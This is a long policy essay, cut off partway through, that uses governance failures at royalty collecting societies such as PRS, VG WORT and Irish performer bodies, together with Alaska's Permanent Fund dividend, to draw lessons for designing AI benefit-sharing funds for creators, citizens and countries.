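# Governance failures in royalty collecting societies as warnings for AI benefit-sharing funds

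## How collecting societies work and why AI funds would face similar problems

A collecting society, which lawyers also call a collective management organisation, licenses creative works for many rightsholders at once, collects the fees and pays them out. Rightsholders are the people and companies with a legal claim to payment for a work, such as songwriters, authors, performers and publishers. In 2006 the international umbrella body for authors' societies had 217 members in 114 countries, according to Kretschmer's *Access and Reward in the Information Society*. PRS for Music, a large society that acts for songwriters, composers and music publishers in Britain, collected £1.24 billion in 2025 and paid out £1.07 billion on 7.8 million works, according to RadioToday's *PRS payouts rise as more music earns royalties* (2026).

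Several proposals would create similar funds for artificial intelligence. An AI benefit-sharing fund collects part of the proceeds of AI and pays them to a defined group. Such funds have almost no track record, so there is little direct evidence about how they go wrong. Collecting societies have pooled and divided money since the 1850s, and an AI fund would have to do many of the same jobs. The societies' problems have included large unclaimed sums, formulas that members could not check, control by the biggest members and high running costs.

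### One licence in place of thousands

In 1847 the French songwriter Ernest Bourget heard a Paris café play his music without permission, and refused to pay for his glass of sugared water. A commercial court ruled for him under a 1793 law that recognised a right to public performance. Kretschmer retells the story to show the practical problem that followed. Bourget could not monitor every café in France for his songs, and café owners could not track down every composer whose music they played. So Bourget, two colleagues and a publisher set up a central agency to do this work for everyone. Its successor, SACEM, dates from 1851 and became the model for the rest of Europe.

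Bourget faced what economists call transaction costs, the costs of finding the owner of a work, agreeing a price and checking that the user keeps to the deal. A society reduces them with a blanket licence, which permits the use of a whole catalogue for one fee, whichever works are used. A radio station signs one contract and can play anything in the catalogue. These costs return quickly when no single licence covers what a business wants to do. Towse (2012), in *Economics of Copyright Collecting Societies and Digital Rights*, cites an estimate that an online music service with a million titles in several European countries might spend up to €260,000, and two years, on negotiating licences. Towse treats the figure as rough. It applies to a market that already had collecting societies, but too many of them, each covering only its own territory and some of the rights.

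The same economics tends to leave one society in charge of each kind of right in each country. A society needs databases of works, people to pay and licensees. These are expensive to build, but adding one more songwriter costs very little, so the average cost falls as the society grows. A rival would have to build its own databases. Towse therefore accepts the standard view that societies are natural monopolies, meaning that one supplier can serve the whole market more cheaply than two. Members' contracts also favour a single society. To sell a licence covering its whole repertoire, a society asks members to hand over their rights exclusively, so they can rarely license the same use themselves.

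Some have doubted that collecting societies' monopolies are permanent. The legal scholar Ariel Katz argued in the mid-2000s that digital tracking would allow owners to deal directly with users, and the European Commission recommended in 2005 that societies compete across borders for online music rights. Towse and Handke (2007), in *Regulating Copyright Collecting Societies*, expected such competition to lead soon back to monopoly, or to a very small group of surviving societies, at the European level. In 2012, Towse reported that hopes for direct digital licensing had faded.

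Small members may benefit from the monopoly. Towse and Handke point out that many societies also act as a trade union, a kind of social insurance and a source of cultural funding, and Kretschmer notes that large rightsholders, whose works are cheaper to track, in effect subsidise small ones. A competitor would recruit the top earners first and leave the old society with the members who cost most to serve. But the monopoly also means that unhappy members have no other society to join.

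### From the radio station to the songwriter

Suppose a radio station pays a society £100,000 a year. The sums are invented, but most of the steps follow the Court of Appeal's description in *Rowntree v PRS* (2026). In that case, Blur's drummer brought a claim against PRS over money it could not match to its owners.

The station signs a blanket licence and pays the same £100,000 whether it plays one song all year or fifty thousand. The pool receives less than it should if the society agrees too low a rate or if a business plays music without a licence.

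*Deductions.* The society first deducts its running costs. At 15%, that leaves £85,000 of £100,000. This rate is realistic for broadcasting, at least historically. By Kretschmer's figures, PRS deducted 14.6% of its broadcasting income in 1999 and 24.5% of its income from places such as pubs, shops and concerts. Some societies also deduct money for cultural projects. These deductions would fund any excessive management pay or pointless projects.

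The station sends PRS a log of 85,000 plays. Many radio stations and most streaming services supply a full record like this. Elsewhere PRS works from a sample. For pubs and restaurants, where it has too little data to sample, it applies the pattern of use from a comparable setting. A song that people play mostly in places PRS doesn't sample will earn less than its share.

*Matching.* The society must now link each play to a registered work, then to the people entitled to a share in it, and finally to a bank account. PRS depends on its members for the first two links. If a writer has a publisher, the publisher registers the song and the writers' shares. A missing registration or a misspelt name can prevent a match. Suppose one play in ten fails to match, 8,500 in all. That is close to the rate at The MLC, which collects songwriters' royalties from streaming services in the United States. Its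 *February 2026 Member Newsletter* (2026) reports that it matched 85% of its 2025 royalties at the first attempt and 90% after going over them again.

The *distribution key* is the formula that divides the pool into individual payments. The simplest key treats every play alike, so if the pool is £85,000 and there are 85,000 plays, each play is worth £1 and a song with 200 plays earns £200. Under the standard PRS arrangement, half goes to the publisher and half to the writers, so a sole writer gets £100. Real keys are more complicated, and whoever writes them can move money from one group of members to another without changing the total.

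Many societies set a minimum payment. If the £100 exceeds it and the writer's details are up to date, the society sends the money. Until then, the money stays in the society's account, where someone has to manage it.

The remaining £8,500 belongs to the unmatched plays. PRS distributes such money in the same proportions as the money it could match. This adds about 11% to every matched payment, so the writer with 200 plays receives £111 instead of £100. Another writer, who also had 200 plays but whose song PRS could not match, receives nothing. The society has still paid out the full £85,000, and its accounts balance.

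### Why a wrong payment is hard to see

A shopkeeper who sells 200 loaves at £1 knows what should be in the till. The songwriter has no such number to start from. Under a blanket licence, as the Court of Appeal explained, no particular use of a song has a value of its own; it acquires one only late in the process, when the society has counted everything else that was played and applied its rules. (Some online licences work differently. Large international streaming services pay PRS by the individual use, and each use has a value attached before distribution begins.)

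To check that £111, the writer would need to know how many plays the station reported in total, how many of them the society failed to match, what it deducted, what key it applied and what it did with the leftovers. The writer might be able to count the 200 plays, but depends on what the society discloses for everything else. In 2007, by Kretschmer's account, societies treated their distribution decisions as internal matters and did not publicise them.

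The example also shows why members may not police their own society. If the society failed to match 17,000 plays instead of 8,500, the first writer's payment would rise from £111 to £125. Writers who are well represented in the database gain from its gaps, so they have no reason to complain. Those who lose receive a small payment or none, which looks the same to them as if their work had rarely been played.

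Most people also have too little at stake to investigate. Few people would hire an accountant over £100, but a big publisher with thousands of songs might. The claim against PRS alleges that publishers have the resources to audit their royalties and are more likely than songwriters to verify them. This is an allegation, not a finding, but it is what one would expect given the sums involved.

*Some Cautionary Tales About Collective Licensing*, by Band and Butler, quotes at length a passage by Katz on Canadian collecting societies. Katz argued that when thousands of owners each have little at stake, none of them bothers to supervise the managers, and insiders gain control. Ordinary companies have this problem too, but a badly run company may lose customers or investors, or someone may buy it and replace the board. Katz thought the Canadian societies faced none of these threats, and that waste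 was therefore "almost inevitable". The argument concerns incentives and does not measure how much waste there was.

Some inaccuracy is reasonable, because closer monitoring costs money that comes out of the same pool. Towse describes societies using playlists and charts as a rather indirect guide to use, and defends this as a trade-off between precision and cost. Spending £20 to find that a writer was owed £103 rather than £100 would waste members' money. But members cannot easily tell from their statements whether an approximation is sensible, careless, or based on a formula that favours somebody else.

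### What the AI funds would share with a society

The funds discussed here would pay creators, citizens or countries. A fund for creators would be contribution-based, paying people according to how much their work or data is judged to have contributed to an AI system. The simplest fund for citizens would be an equal-dividend fund, which would pay every eligible person the same amount. A fund for countries would divide money among states by population, need or another agreed rule. All three pool the money before dividing it and put one administrator between those who pay and those who receive. They also have many recipients, each with little at stake. In a fund for countries, this is true of the people who are supposed to benefit rather than the governments, which number only a couple of hundred.

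AI funds would most closely resemble collecting societies if they paid creators. A developer that makes one bulk payment to train a model on millions of texts sets no price on any of them, so each author's share would depend entirely on a formula, as it does in a collecting society. A fund that pays every citizen an equal dividend avoids this problem, since anyone can compare their payment with a neighbour's. It would still have to decide who is eligible, find them, keep the money safe and control its own costs.

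One pooled fund for creators already exists, though it came out of a lawsuit and will close once it has paid out. The Anthropic Copyright Settlement pays the owners of copyright in books on a fixed list, under an agreement between the AI company Anthropic and the rightsholders who sued it. The court gave final approval on 20 July 2026. The administrator was due to notify claimants on 13 November if it had scheduled a payment for one of their books. Claimants had until 20 November to dispute the allocation, and the administrator expected to start paying the following week. Payment for a disputed book waits for a later round. The settlement involves a list of works, a search for their owners, a division of the money and a short window for objections, but no blanket licence or usage log.

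### How far to trust the record

Much of the criticism of collecting societies comes from lists of scandals. Band and Butler's 2013 article is a long list of this kind and needs to be used carefully. It covers embezzlement, excessive overheads, secrecy and overcharging in about thirty countries, with some cases going back to the 1960s.

Jonathan Band and Brandon Butler, who wrote the paper, were not neutral. By 2017, Band had spent more than twenty years representing libraries and technology associations on copyright, including the Library Copyright Alliance, according to C&RL News' *Washington Hotline*. Butler was director of public policy initiatives at the Association of Research Libraries until July 2013, when he moved to American University, according to the biographical note in NISO's *Brandon Butler*. Libraries either pay for collective licences or argue that they do not need them,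 so both lawyers had worked for the side opposite the collecting societies. They say openly that their purpose is to "tell the other side of the story", and they state in a footnote that they did not independently verify the reports they rely on, many of which come from trade magazines and blogs. The paper lists a conviction for price-fixing in Brazil alongside an accusation by musicians in Ghana.

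Band and Butler's entry on Access Copyright, the Canadian society for printed works, shows their slant. Using an analysis by the law professor Michael Geist, they report that authors received less than 10% of the society's 2011 revenue. The arithmetic is correct, at about $3.1 million out of $33.7 million. But $10 million of that revenue was on hold until court cases ended, and another $6.7 million went to foreign societies, which have their own authors to pay. Administrative costs would have been a fairer complaint. They were $8.7 million, or 26% of revenue, compared with Towse's range of around 8 to 20% for British societies.

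The larger problem is selection. Kretschmer estimated that the European Union alone had more than 150 collecting societies, and Band and Butler do not report how many of them went a decade without a failure. Their collection of failures therefore cannot show whether embezzlement occurs in one society in five or one in a hundred. Nor can it support their conclusion that the conditions that would keep societies honest "seldom, if ever, obtain", which is a claim about frequency. It can show that a particular failure is possible and suggest how it happened. A single well-documented case is enough for that, preferably one supported by a court judgment or an audit.

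It also leaves out what societies pay their members. The Authors' Licensing and Collecting Society (ALCS) collects money for writers when, for instance, schools and businesses photocopy their work or foreign broadcasters retransmit it. In October 2026 ALCS reported payments of £46 million for the year and a membership of over 130,000. The September payment came to £12,402,911 for 31,569 members, according to ALCS's *September 2026 distribution* (2026). That averages £393 each, but 60.6% of the recipients got between £10 and £100, and only 0.4%, about 126 people, got more than £10,000. ALCS's *Your distribution questions answered* (2026) explains that September is the smaller of two annual rounds and that most members receive money only in March. In March 2025 more than 111,000 writers shared over £35 million, according to ALCS's *Review of the Year 2024–2025* (2025).

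Few of these people would have collected anything by themselves. A novelist wouldn't chase a school for £40 of photocopying, and the school couldn't deal separately with every novelist who tried. ALCS doesn't seem to be holding back the money either. According to its *Annual Transparency Report 2024/2025* (2025), it collected £45.2 million in the financial year 2024/25 and paid out over £47 million, some of it presumably from earlier years. These totals don't show whether each writer received the right amount. The invented society above also paid out everything it had to divide, including the £100 it owed to a writer it never found.

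## Deciding who is entitled to the money

The songwriter who missed out on £100 had a clear claim, because a station had played the song and copyright law gives songwriters a right to payment when that happens. The founders of an AI benefit-sharing fund would have no such claims to start from, so they would have to decide who was entitled to the money before anyone could look for recipients.

An AI benefit-sharing fund could base entitlement on contribution, as in a fund for creators, or on membership, as in an equal dividend for every citizen or resident. It could also base entitlement on need or harm, which in current proposals means paying poorer countries or workers who lose their jobs to AI.

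### Contribution, membership and need

The argument for paying contributors is the one Bourget made in the café, that a business should pay people when it profits from their work. In November 2025 a Munich court accepted a version of this argument for AI, according to RightsTech's *GEMA wins landmark ruling against OpenAI over ChatGPT’s use of song lyrics* (2025). The court ruled that OpenAI should have obtained licences for German song lyrics in the repertoire of GEMA, the German music society, before using them to train and run ChatGPT. Contributors who win such cases have a legal right to payment and don't depend on a government's goodwill.

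Entitlement is hard to decide because almost everyone who has published anything has contributed a little. In the Munich case, ChatGPT could reproduce the lyrics when prompted, which makes their use fairly easy to prove. Many texts leave no such trace, so a fund would have to base payments for them on a proxy, such as the number of titles or words. The people who wrote the most would then receive the most, and a clerk who lost a job to AI but had never published anything would get nothing.

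The membership argument is that everyone has a stake in AI because AI companies use resources they don't pay for. Joseph Blasi, who studies employee ownership at Rutgers University, says in the ImpactAlpha interview *Joseph Blasi* that these companies get the internet and the backbone of the electricity system free. He compares their owners to a handful of colonists who held vast land grants from the British king but did not end up owning the whole country.

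But an equal payment goes to millionaires as well as laid-off clerks, and it spreads the money thinly. In *Can a Sovereign Wealth Fund Secure America's Future?*, an opinion piece in The Fulcrum, Steven Hill estimates that 5% stakes in OpenAI and the other big AI companies, an idea OpenAI's chief executive has floated, would be worth around $800 billion. Shared among some 340 million Americans, that would be a one-time payment of about $2,350 each.

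Blasi would therefore start with retirees whose jobs AI had affected, rather than paying everybody at once. Affected workers close to retirement would come next, followed by young children, who would receive a "baby bond" even though they have no jobs for AI to affect. The plan excludes the top 10% of earners in each state and requires recipients to do some weekly work for non-profits. Putting affected workers and retirees first directs money to people AI has harmed, but that harm is difficult to prove. An employer that cuts staff during a slump may blame AI, and one that replaces people with software may not mention it. Blasi leaves the definition of "most affected" to Congress and the state legislatures, so the groups with the strongest lobbies might well get the definition written in their favor.

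The argument for paying countries according to need is that AI's gains may otherwise reach them late or not at all. *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing*, by Clare, Manning and Dennis, lists three things that rich countries and companies could share: money, computing resources and access to AI systems. Money gives recipients the most freedom. However, the benefits may spread without a fund, since people in over 150 countries have downloaded open models. A more serious objection is that paying countries will want to choose the recipients. Clare and colleagues expect states with leading AI industries to be selective, and warn that these states could use a recipient's dependence to influence it. *AI Benefit-Sharing Framework*, by Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2025), ties sharing to "conditions of safety" and sets out what poorer states would need to be ready for it.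 If a fund made readiness a condition of payment, some of the neediest countries would probably fail to meet it.

The basis for entitlement also determines what can go wrong later. A fund for contributors takes on every job of a collecting society, including matching and a distribution key. A fund for displaced workers needs no catalogue of works, but its staff must judge claims one by one, which is expensive and leaves room for favouritism. A fund for poorer countries has few recipients, and they are easy to find, but it has less control over what their governments do with the money. An equal dividend is the simplest to run because it needs no matching to works and only a single division, but politicians can still divert the money.

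### Equal payments in Alaska

The Alaska Permanent Fund, which the state invests, has paid residents an equal dividend each year for more than forty years. ImpactAlpha reports that the fund began in 1977 with $734,000 of oil income, and Fortune (2025) reports that it held about $83 billion in September 2025.

To qualify for Alaska's Permanent Fund dividend, an applicant must have lived in the state for the whole of the previous calendar year and intend to stay. Children qualify too. Long absences and some criminal convictions rule people out. Residents must apply each year, and applications for 2026 opened on 1 January (KTOO, *Hey Alaskans, it’s time to file for your PFD*, 2026).

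Over 600,000 people receive the dividend, out of a population of roughly 740,000. The rest include newcomers and others who don't qualify, and people who qualify but never apply. Even this simple test produces a backlog. In spring 2026 the state was still making monthly payments on applications for 2025 and earlier years, according to the Alaska Permanent Fund Dividend Division's *2026 PFD Filing Season* (2026).

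For decades, a formula in state law set the amount of the Alaska Permanent Fund dividend. The state added up the fund's net income over five years, took 21% of the total, set aside half of that for dividends and divided it among the eligible applicants. In 2016, after a fall in oil prices had caused a large state budget deficit, Governor Bill Walker vetoed about half of the dividend money. The following June, legislators set the amount themselves in the budget, and eligible Alaskans got $1,100 each (Hughes, 2017, *PFD amount announced*).

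A serving state senator and two former ones had meanwhile sued over the veto, but the Alaska Supreme Court ruled against them in August 2017. It held that the legislature must appropriate money for the dividend every year, as it does for other state spending, so legislators may approve less than the formula gives and the governor may veto part of what they approve. Alaska's constitution protects the fund's principal but not the dividend.

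Alaska's governor and legislators now negotiate the size of the Permanent Fund dividend each year. In 2024 it was $1,702, including a one-off $298.17 for energy costs, according to Juneau Empire's *This year's Permanent Fund Dividend is $1,702*. For 2025, Governor Mike Dunleavy proposed about $3,900 and legislators approved $1,000, the smallest dividend in the state's history after adjusting for inflation, according to KMXT's *The 2025 Alaska Permanent Fund dividend will be $1,000* (2025). For 2026, Dunleavy proposed roughly $3,600. Residents got $1,000 again, plus $200 because the Iran war had raised oil prices and the state's revenue, according to Sabbatini's *Payment of $1,200 PFDs begins Oct. 1* (2026). The 2025 payments totaled a little over $600 million, less than 1% of the fund's value.

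Alaska's experience shows how little openness protects an equal dividend. When the state cut its dividend, every resident could see the cut and work out what the old formula would have paid, but it went through anyway. Blasi says politicians decided to "raid" the dividend to close a budget gap, which is a bit harsh, because voters elected these legislators and the fund's earnings also pay for public services that Alaskans use. Still, Alaskans are entitled only to what the legislature votes, whereas a songwriter who receives too little from a society can at least sue for the rest.

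A smaller choice for anyone copying Alaska's scheme is whether to fix the total or the individual payment. Legislators ordinarily vote a total, which the state divides by the number of recipients, but in 2025 they fixed the individual payment, according to Juneau Empire's *Alaska’s 2025 Permanent Fund dividend will be $1,000* (2025). When the total is fixed, every resident who forgets to apply slightly raises the others' payments, much as unmatched plays did for the songwriters PRS could identify. Fixing the individual payment removes that gain.

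### The publishers' share at VG WORT

The dispute at VG WORT, the German society for written works, was about whether one whole class of recipients had any claim to the money, whereas Alaskans argue about how much each recipient should get.

Authors and publishers founded VG WORT together in 1958. Much of its income comes from a levy on devices. German law lets people copy texts for private use, and the makers and importers of printers, computers, phones and similar equipment pay the levy to compensate for the copying. The levy for text brought in €60.5 million of VG WORT's €150.6 million income in 2025, according to its annual report, *Geschäftsbericht 2025*.

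VG WORT divided such money by flat shares. Publishers usually got half, according to *Current case-law on joint exercise of rights by publishers and authors* (2016), a paper for EU governments. In a statement to the German parliament, VG WORT (2016) said the trouble began with a 2002 reform of copyright contracts, which cast doubt on the publishers' share. Parliament changed the law from January 2008 specifically to preserve the flat share, but the change did not work, and an author sued in late 2011.

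While that case was still in the courts, the EU's Court of Justice ruled in November 2015, in a Belgian dispute known as HP/Reprobel, that publishers are not rightsholders for the purposes of this compensation. Germany's Federal Court of Justice decided the VG WORT case on similar lines on 21 April 2016. It held that a society may pay only those whose rights earned the money. Book publishers have no copyright of their own in the works they publish, so they can claim only what an author has passed on to them. An author can pass on a claim to compensation only once it exists, so a contract signed beforehand gives the publisher no claim unless the money ends up with the author.

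VG WORT then had to get the money back. It demanded about €100 million from publishers for 2012 to 2015, according to the German government's reply to questions in parliament, *Verlegerbeteiligung in der Verwertungsgesellschaft WORT* (2017). It pursued only claims that had not yet expired, and the government did not know how much VG WORT had paid to the wrong people since 2002. The International Publishers Association reported an estimate of over €300 million, but that seems to cover several societies and dates from soon after the ruling.

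In late October 2016 VG WORT gave publishers until 30 November to repay in full. Four days before the deadline its members, including publishers, unanimously adopted a softer plan that let authors waive some of their back pay in favour of their publisher. If an author gave up €500, VG WORT reduced its demand on that author's publisher by €500. The procedure was anonymous, presumably so that publishers couldn't pressure authors who refused.

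Authors who waived nothing would be paid even if their publisher never repaid. VG WORT would cover any shortfall from reserves, starting with late levy income for 2002 to 2007 that it had been unable to allocate to individuals. The supervisor, the German Patent and Trade Mark Office, had no objection, although this meant authors in the 2010s could be compensated with money earned by authors a decade earlier. In April 2017, a year after the judgment, the government had no final figures for what publishers had repaid or authors had waived.

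The problem also arose in music. In November 2016 a Berlin appeal court ruled that GEMA could no longer pay publishers as before, according to GEMA (2016). Two GEMA members had argued that they alone had brought the rights into the society. The court relied mainly on their publishing contracts, which did not make clear how the publisher would share in the money.

The publishers had a reasonable defence. Jessica Sänger, a lawyer for the German book trade association, told the International Publishers Association that parliament had clearly intended publishers to have a share and that the society had paid it for decades under government supervision. Sänger thought parliament had drafted the law badly. Publishers also invest in books, and a society that represents both authors and publishers may bargain better with device makers than authors could alone. The association warned that repayment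 might put some publishers out of business.

Verweyen (2016), a lawyer who took the authors' side before the same parliamentary committee, replied that the flat share had unlawfully deprived authors of their property. Neither argument answers the other, because the publishers had good reasons why a law *should* give them a share, but no law validly did. VG WORT kept paying publishers even though, as Sänger acknowledged, it had been warning them since 2012 that it might want the money back.

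### How publishers got their share back

Parliament quickly changed the law. From 24 December 2016, an author could agree to share the money with the publisher, either after publication or when registering the work with VG WORT. The author could therefore decide after the contract was signed.

A 2019 EU directive allowed member states to give publishers a share of the compensation by law, and Germany did so from June 2021. A publisher to whom the author has granted rights in a work can now claim its share without asking the author again. In return, the law promised authors at least two-thirds, more than the half that many had received.

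The proposed minimum share for authors was weakened during drafting. *Stellungnahme zum Diskussionsentwurf „Erstes Gesetz zur Anpassung des Urheberrechts“* (2020) describes an early draft with a plain two-thirds minimum. By March 2021, the government's bill let the society set a different share, according to *Stellungnahme zu den Regelungen der Verlegerbeteiligung im Gesetzentwurf der Bundesregierung* (2021), VG WORT's position paper on the bill. At the time, authors received 70% for fiction and journalism but only 50% for academic books. VG WORT interpreted the bill as allowing it to keep the 50% share if its governing bodies voted for it again, which would make the two-thirds share a default rather than a minimum.

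VG WORT raised another awkward case in 2020. Many academic authors never sign up with it, but it still collects the levy on their works. If a publisher's right depended on the author receiving money, the publishers of these works would get nothing. VG WORT asked for different wording so that they would be paid, which would allow a publisher to receive money for a book whose author received none.

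A second dispute about who is entitled to payment is still in the courts. In 2019 an academic author sued over VG WORT's payments to editors of collected volumes and its grants for academic publishing. A Munich appeal court held in 2023 that the rules for both were unlawful, and in November 2024 the Federal Court of Justice referred questions about the grants to the EU court. In February 2026 an adviser to that court, Advocate General Szpunar, proposed allowing societies to fund cultural work that also benefits people who hold no rights, as long as rightsholders still get fair compensation. Flechsig (2026), in *No cultural funding from a collecting society at its own discretion*, argues that the proposal has no legal basis, because a society must act for the people whose rights it manages. This time VG WORT has stopped the disputed payments to editors until the courts finish, so it won't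 have to recover them later, though editors may wait years for money they turn out to be owed.

### What the founding law has to fix

A contribution-based AI fund would face the VG WORT problem from the start. A translated novel in a training set may have an author, a translator, an illustrator and a publisher, and the contracts between them probably predate the technology. The law that creates the fund should therefore name each class of recipient and state whether it has its own claim or only one assigned by someone else. Legislators have considerable freedom here and can include businesses as well as creators. In May 2026 the Court of Justice of the European Union confirmed that member states may entitle press publishers to fair payment when online services use their publications (*Die Mitgliedstaaten können vorsehen, dass Presseverlage einen Anspruch auf eine angemessene Vergütung*, 2026).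 German publishers lost in 2016 because parliament had not given them a valid claim, though it could create one.

The law also needs to state each class's share as a number. If it said only "an appropriate share", whoever runs the fund would decide the split. Fixed shares will be wrong for some works, because a publisher who commissions and heavily edits a textbook does more than one who prints a finished thesis. But recipients can check a fixed share, and a fund would spend much of its money assessing each publisher's effort on millions of works.

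Someone must also have the power to change the shares, since no split will stay right forever. Alaska gives that power to politicians who need the same money for other things each year. German law lets VG WORT depart from the statutory split, but the society's own rules require its author and publisher groups to agree on important decisions. That veto protects authors against a cut, but it also protects a publisher's share that has become too large. It might be better to let only the legislature change the shares, in a separate law rather than the annual budget, and only for income the fund has not yet collected. A determined majority could still change them, but the change would be slower and harder to hide, and nobody would have to pay money back.

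The law should also cover unforeseen income. The German bill of 2021 identified the payments publishers could share by citing particular parts of the copyright statute. VG WORT soon noticed that this left out new payments from online platforms, which were in a separate law. It now wants authors and publishers to receive income from licences for AI training, and possibly from a new right to payment for what AI systems produce. Unless legislators say how to divide that money, authors and publishers may end up in court over it again.

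## Identifying recipients and matching payments to them

Once the law has given authors two-thirds of the money, a collecting society still has to find them. This would probably be harder for an AI benefit-sharing fund for creators, because many creators would never have heard of the fund.

### From a logged play to a bank account

Matching takes four steps, and a failure at any of them stops the payment.

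A society starts with a *usage report*, a list of what a station, streaming service or concert promoter has played. Streaming services usually list recordings by title and performer. A promoter may forget to send a setlist, or may send one that gives a description such as "new slow song" instead of a title.

The society then has to identify the *work*, the song that the songwriter owns, from the recording that the service reported. One song may exist in hundreds of recordings, and dozens of unrelated songs may share a title such as "Home". If the writer never registered the song, the society has nothing to match the recording to.

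A registered work should list *ownership shares*, a percentage for each writer and publisher. If two co-writers have each registered 60%, the shares add up to 120% and at least one share is wrong. If a third writer never registered, the total may fall short of 100%, or the other two may have divided the whole work between them.

Finally, the society needs *payee details*. It may know that Maria Lopez wrote a quarter of the song without knowing which Maria Lopez she is, whether she is still alive or where she banks.

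Small failure rates add up over four steps. If each step worked for 97% of plays and failures were independent, only about 89% of plays would get through all four (0.97⁴).

The US Copyright Office commissioned the music-business journalist Susan Butler to survey how collecting societies around the world match royalties to recipients. According to the Office's summary of her survey, *Collective Rights Management Practices Around the World*, societies compile their data from writers' and publishers' registrations, agreements with foreign societies and existing ownership databases. When routine matching by software and staff fails, societies may send members lists of unidentified works, post the lists online, advertise in newspapers or use audio fingerprinting, which recognises a recording by its sound.

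According to the Office's summary, The MLC, the American society for streaming royalties, has no members who choose to join. Most societies can ask writers to register their songs when they join, but The MLC also collects for writers who have never given it any information. An AI fund set up by law would be in the same position, but unlike The MLC, it would start without a catalogue.

### Paying too few people or the wrong ones

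Software often finds only a likely match. It can score each candidate by how closely the title, performer and writer agree, and the society can pay automatically when the score passes a chosen threshold.

In another invented example, a society has 10,000 plays to match, each worth £1. With a strict threshold, its software accepts 8,500 matches, of which 1% are wrong. The society pays £8,415 to the right people and £85 to the wrong ones, and £1,500 stays unpaid. With a looser threshold, the software accepts 9,500 matches, of which 5% are wrong. The society then pays £9,025 to the right people and £475 to the wrong ones, and £500 stays unpaid.

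An overall error rate of 5% averages easy matches with doubtful ones, so the rate among the doubtful ones can be much higher. Loosening the threshold added 1,000 matches, of which 390 were wrong.

The better threshold depends mostly on what the society does with unpaid money. If it holds the money and keeps looking for the recipients, the strict threshold is safer, because the society can still pay a late claimant but may struggle to recover a mistaken payment, as VG WORT found with its publishers. If the society soon shares out the leftovers among everyone it has already identified, most of that £1,500 also goes to the wrong people, so the looser threshold would do less harm.

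Staff can check the doubtful cases by hand, but only where the unpaid sum is large enough to justify the cost, so this tends to help popular works.

A society that publishes only its match rate can raise it by accepting less reliable matches. To guard against this, a fund would have to recheck a random sample of its payments and show members how many went to the wrong person, alongside its match rate.

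### Concerts and clubs with no record of the music

When a band performs in Britain, the promoter pays PRS a percentage of the ticket sales, and PRS needs the setlist to pass the money on. In July 2025 the Guardian went through entries on PRS's website and counted 106,000 performances for which PRS had collected money but not distributed it, according to Pollstar's *UK Performing Rights Society Failed To Pay Out Millions*. Some dated back to 2022. Almost three-quarters were pop gigs, mostly in grassroots venues, though the list also included Ronan Keating and 10cc. PRS knew who had played at each performance, where and when, but not which songs they had played.

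PRS replied that it was "simply incorrect" to suggest that it withholds royalties. It has a team that researches setlists by hand, staff who collect them at festivals, and an online form for members. Songwriters have up to three years to claim live royalties, or seven for classical music, so a missed payment can still arrive in a later round. PRS also pointed out that venues and promoters have a contractual duty to supply setlists.

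The Guardian's count cannot show how well PRS matches royalties to recipients, because Pollstar gives no total number of concerts to compare it with, and some entries may be recent gigs whose setlists had not yet arrived. The sums also look small. The Guardian saw a document that put unclaimed royalties for 2019 at £2.7 million, whereas PRS paid out £1.02 billion in 2024. If 2019 was typical and the figure covers the same sort of concert, the average is less than £100 a performance. But much of the missing money belongs to songwriters whose work is played at small venues, and £100 may matter more to them than to well-known musicians.

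More generally, the promoter has the setlist but loses nothing by failing to send it, since the fee is the same either way. PRS notes that songwriters cannot always be present when somebody performs their work. A fund could give payers a reason to report by charging them more when their records are incomplete.

On 29 June 2026 the Court of Appeal upheld the decision to strike out the claim against PRS by Blur's drummer, as Brick Court Chambers reported in *Court of Appeal upholds strike-out of Blur drummer’s CPO claim* (2026). The judges considered that PRS had taken reasonable and proportionate steps to distribute money accurately, according to a press release from PRS's own lawyers on Mondaq. But the claim accused PRS of favouring publishers over songwriters, so it did not test how PRS handles missing setlists.

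Nightclub sets are less well documented than concerts. A DJ may play dozens of records in a night, many of them obscure, without announcing any. The Quietus' *Only 36 Percent of UK Club Royalties Go to the Right People* reports on a six-month audit by Fair Play, an industry watchdog, which found that only 36% of British club performance royalties go to the right artists. Fair Play estimated that £5.7 million a year in electronic music royalties goes to the wrong ones. Fewer than 7% of nightclubs use music recognition technology, which identifies records from their sound, and DJs voluntarily submit details of only 5% of recorded performances.

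The Quietus does not include a reply from the societies or explain how Fair Play calculated the 36%. The calculation must have been difficult, because missing records cause the wrong payments, and an auditor would need those records to find the errors. With so few clubs using recognition technology, Fair Play presumably relied on estimates for much of the rest. The 36% is therefore less reliable than the figures for recognition technology and DJ reports, which are easier to count. But even judging by those figures, the societies seem to distribute most club money based on samples or guesses.

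The societies could reduce these errors by paying for more recognition devices. An AI developer would be in a better position than a nightclub, because it could keep a list of the files it trains on. But it would need to keep the list from the start, and the fund would need a legal right to see it.

### Who sang on the record

The dispute in Ireland is about the performers on a recording. A song usually has a few writers, but a recording can involve a singer, a band, backing vocalists and session musicians, and the record company may not have written down all their names.

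Phonographic Performance Ireland (PPI) is the record companies' licensing body, and Recorded Artists Actors Performers (RAAP) distributes royalties to more than 5,000 performers. Irish businesses and broadcasters paid about €13.8 million for recorded music in 2024, of which about €2.9 million went to performers, according to The Irish Times' *Music royalties dispute affecting thousands of artists nears resolution* (2025). RAAP sued PPI and the Irish state in 2016 over how PPI divides the money. In a press release quoted in Nialler9's *European Court of Justice rules to increase musicians' recorded earnings*, RAAP accused PPI of "diverting performer monies to record labels".

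In October 2026, the High Court heard that a database had listed one of Abba's singers as a vocalist on a song by the Irish singer Daniel O'Donnell (The Irish Times, *Database ‘listed Abba singer as a vocalist on Daniel O’Donnell song’*, 2026). This was a statement made in court, not a finding, and PPI is defending the claim. Wrong credits may account for very little of the gap between €13.8 million and €2.9 million, because RAAP is challenging PPI's payment system as a whole.

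A false credit is harder to detect than a missing one. Suppose three singers share a fee equally and somebody adds a fourth by mistake. Each real singer's share drops from a third to a quarter, but the entry would pass a routine check because it has a full set of names and the shares still add up to 100%. Only someone who knows who performed on the recording would notice. If the record company supplies the names and also keeps whatever the performers don't claim, it has little reason to look for performers missing from the list.

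### How the Anthropic settlement found its authors

The Anthropic settlement shows how an administrator with a large budget and court supervision can match AI-related payments to recipients. Anthropic had downloaded about 7 million files from the pirate libraries LibGen and PiLiMi, and handed them over because authors had sued.

The authors' lawyers and experts matched the files using the ISBNs (standard book numbers) inside the texts and the descriptions that users of the pirate libraries had typed in. They compared the results with Copyright Office records and ISBN databases and checked many by hand. About 3 million files were duplicates. That left roughly 4 million different works, around 2.5 million of them in languages other than English, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Notice of $1.5 Billion Proposed Class Action Settlement*.

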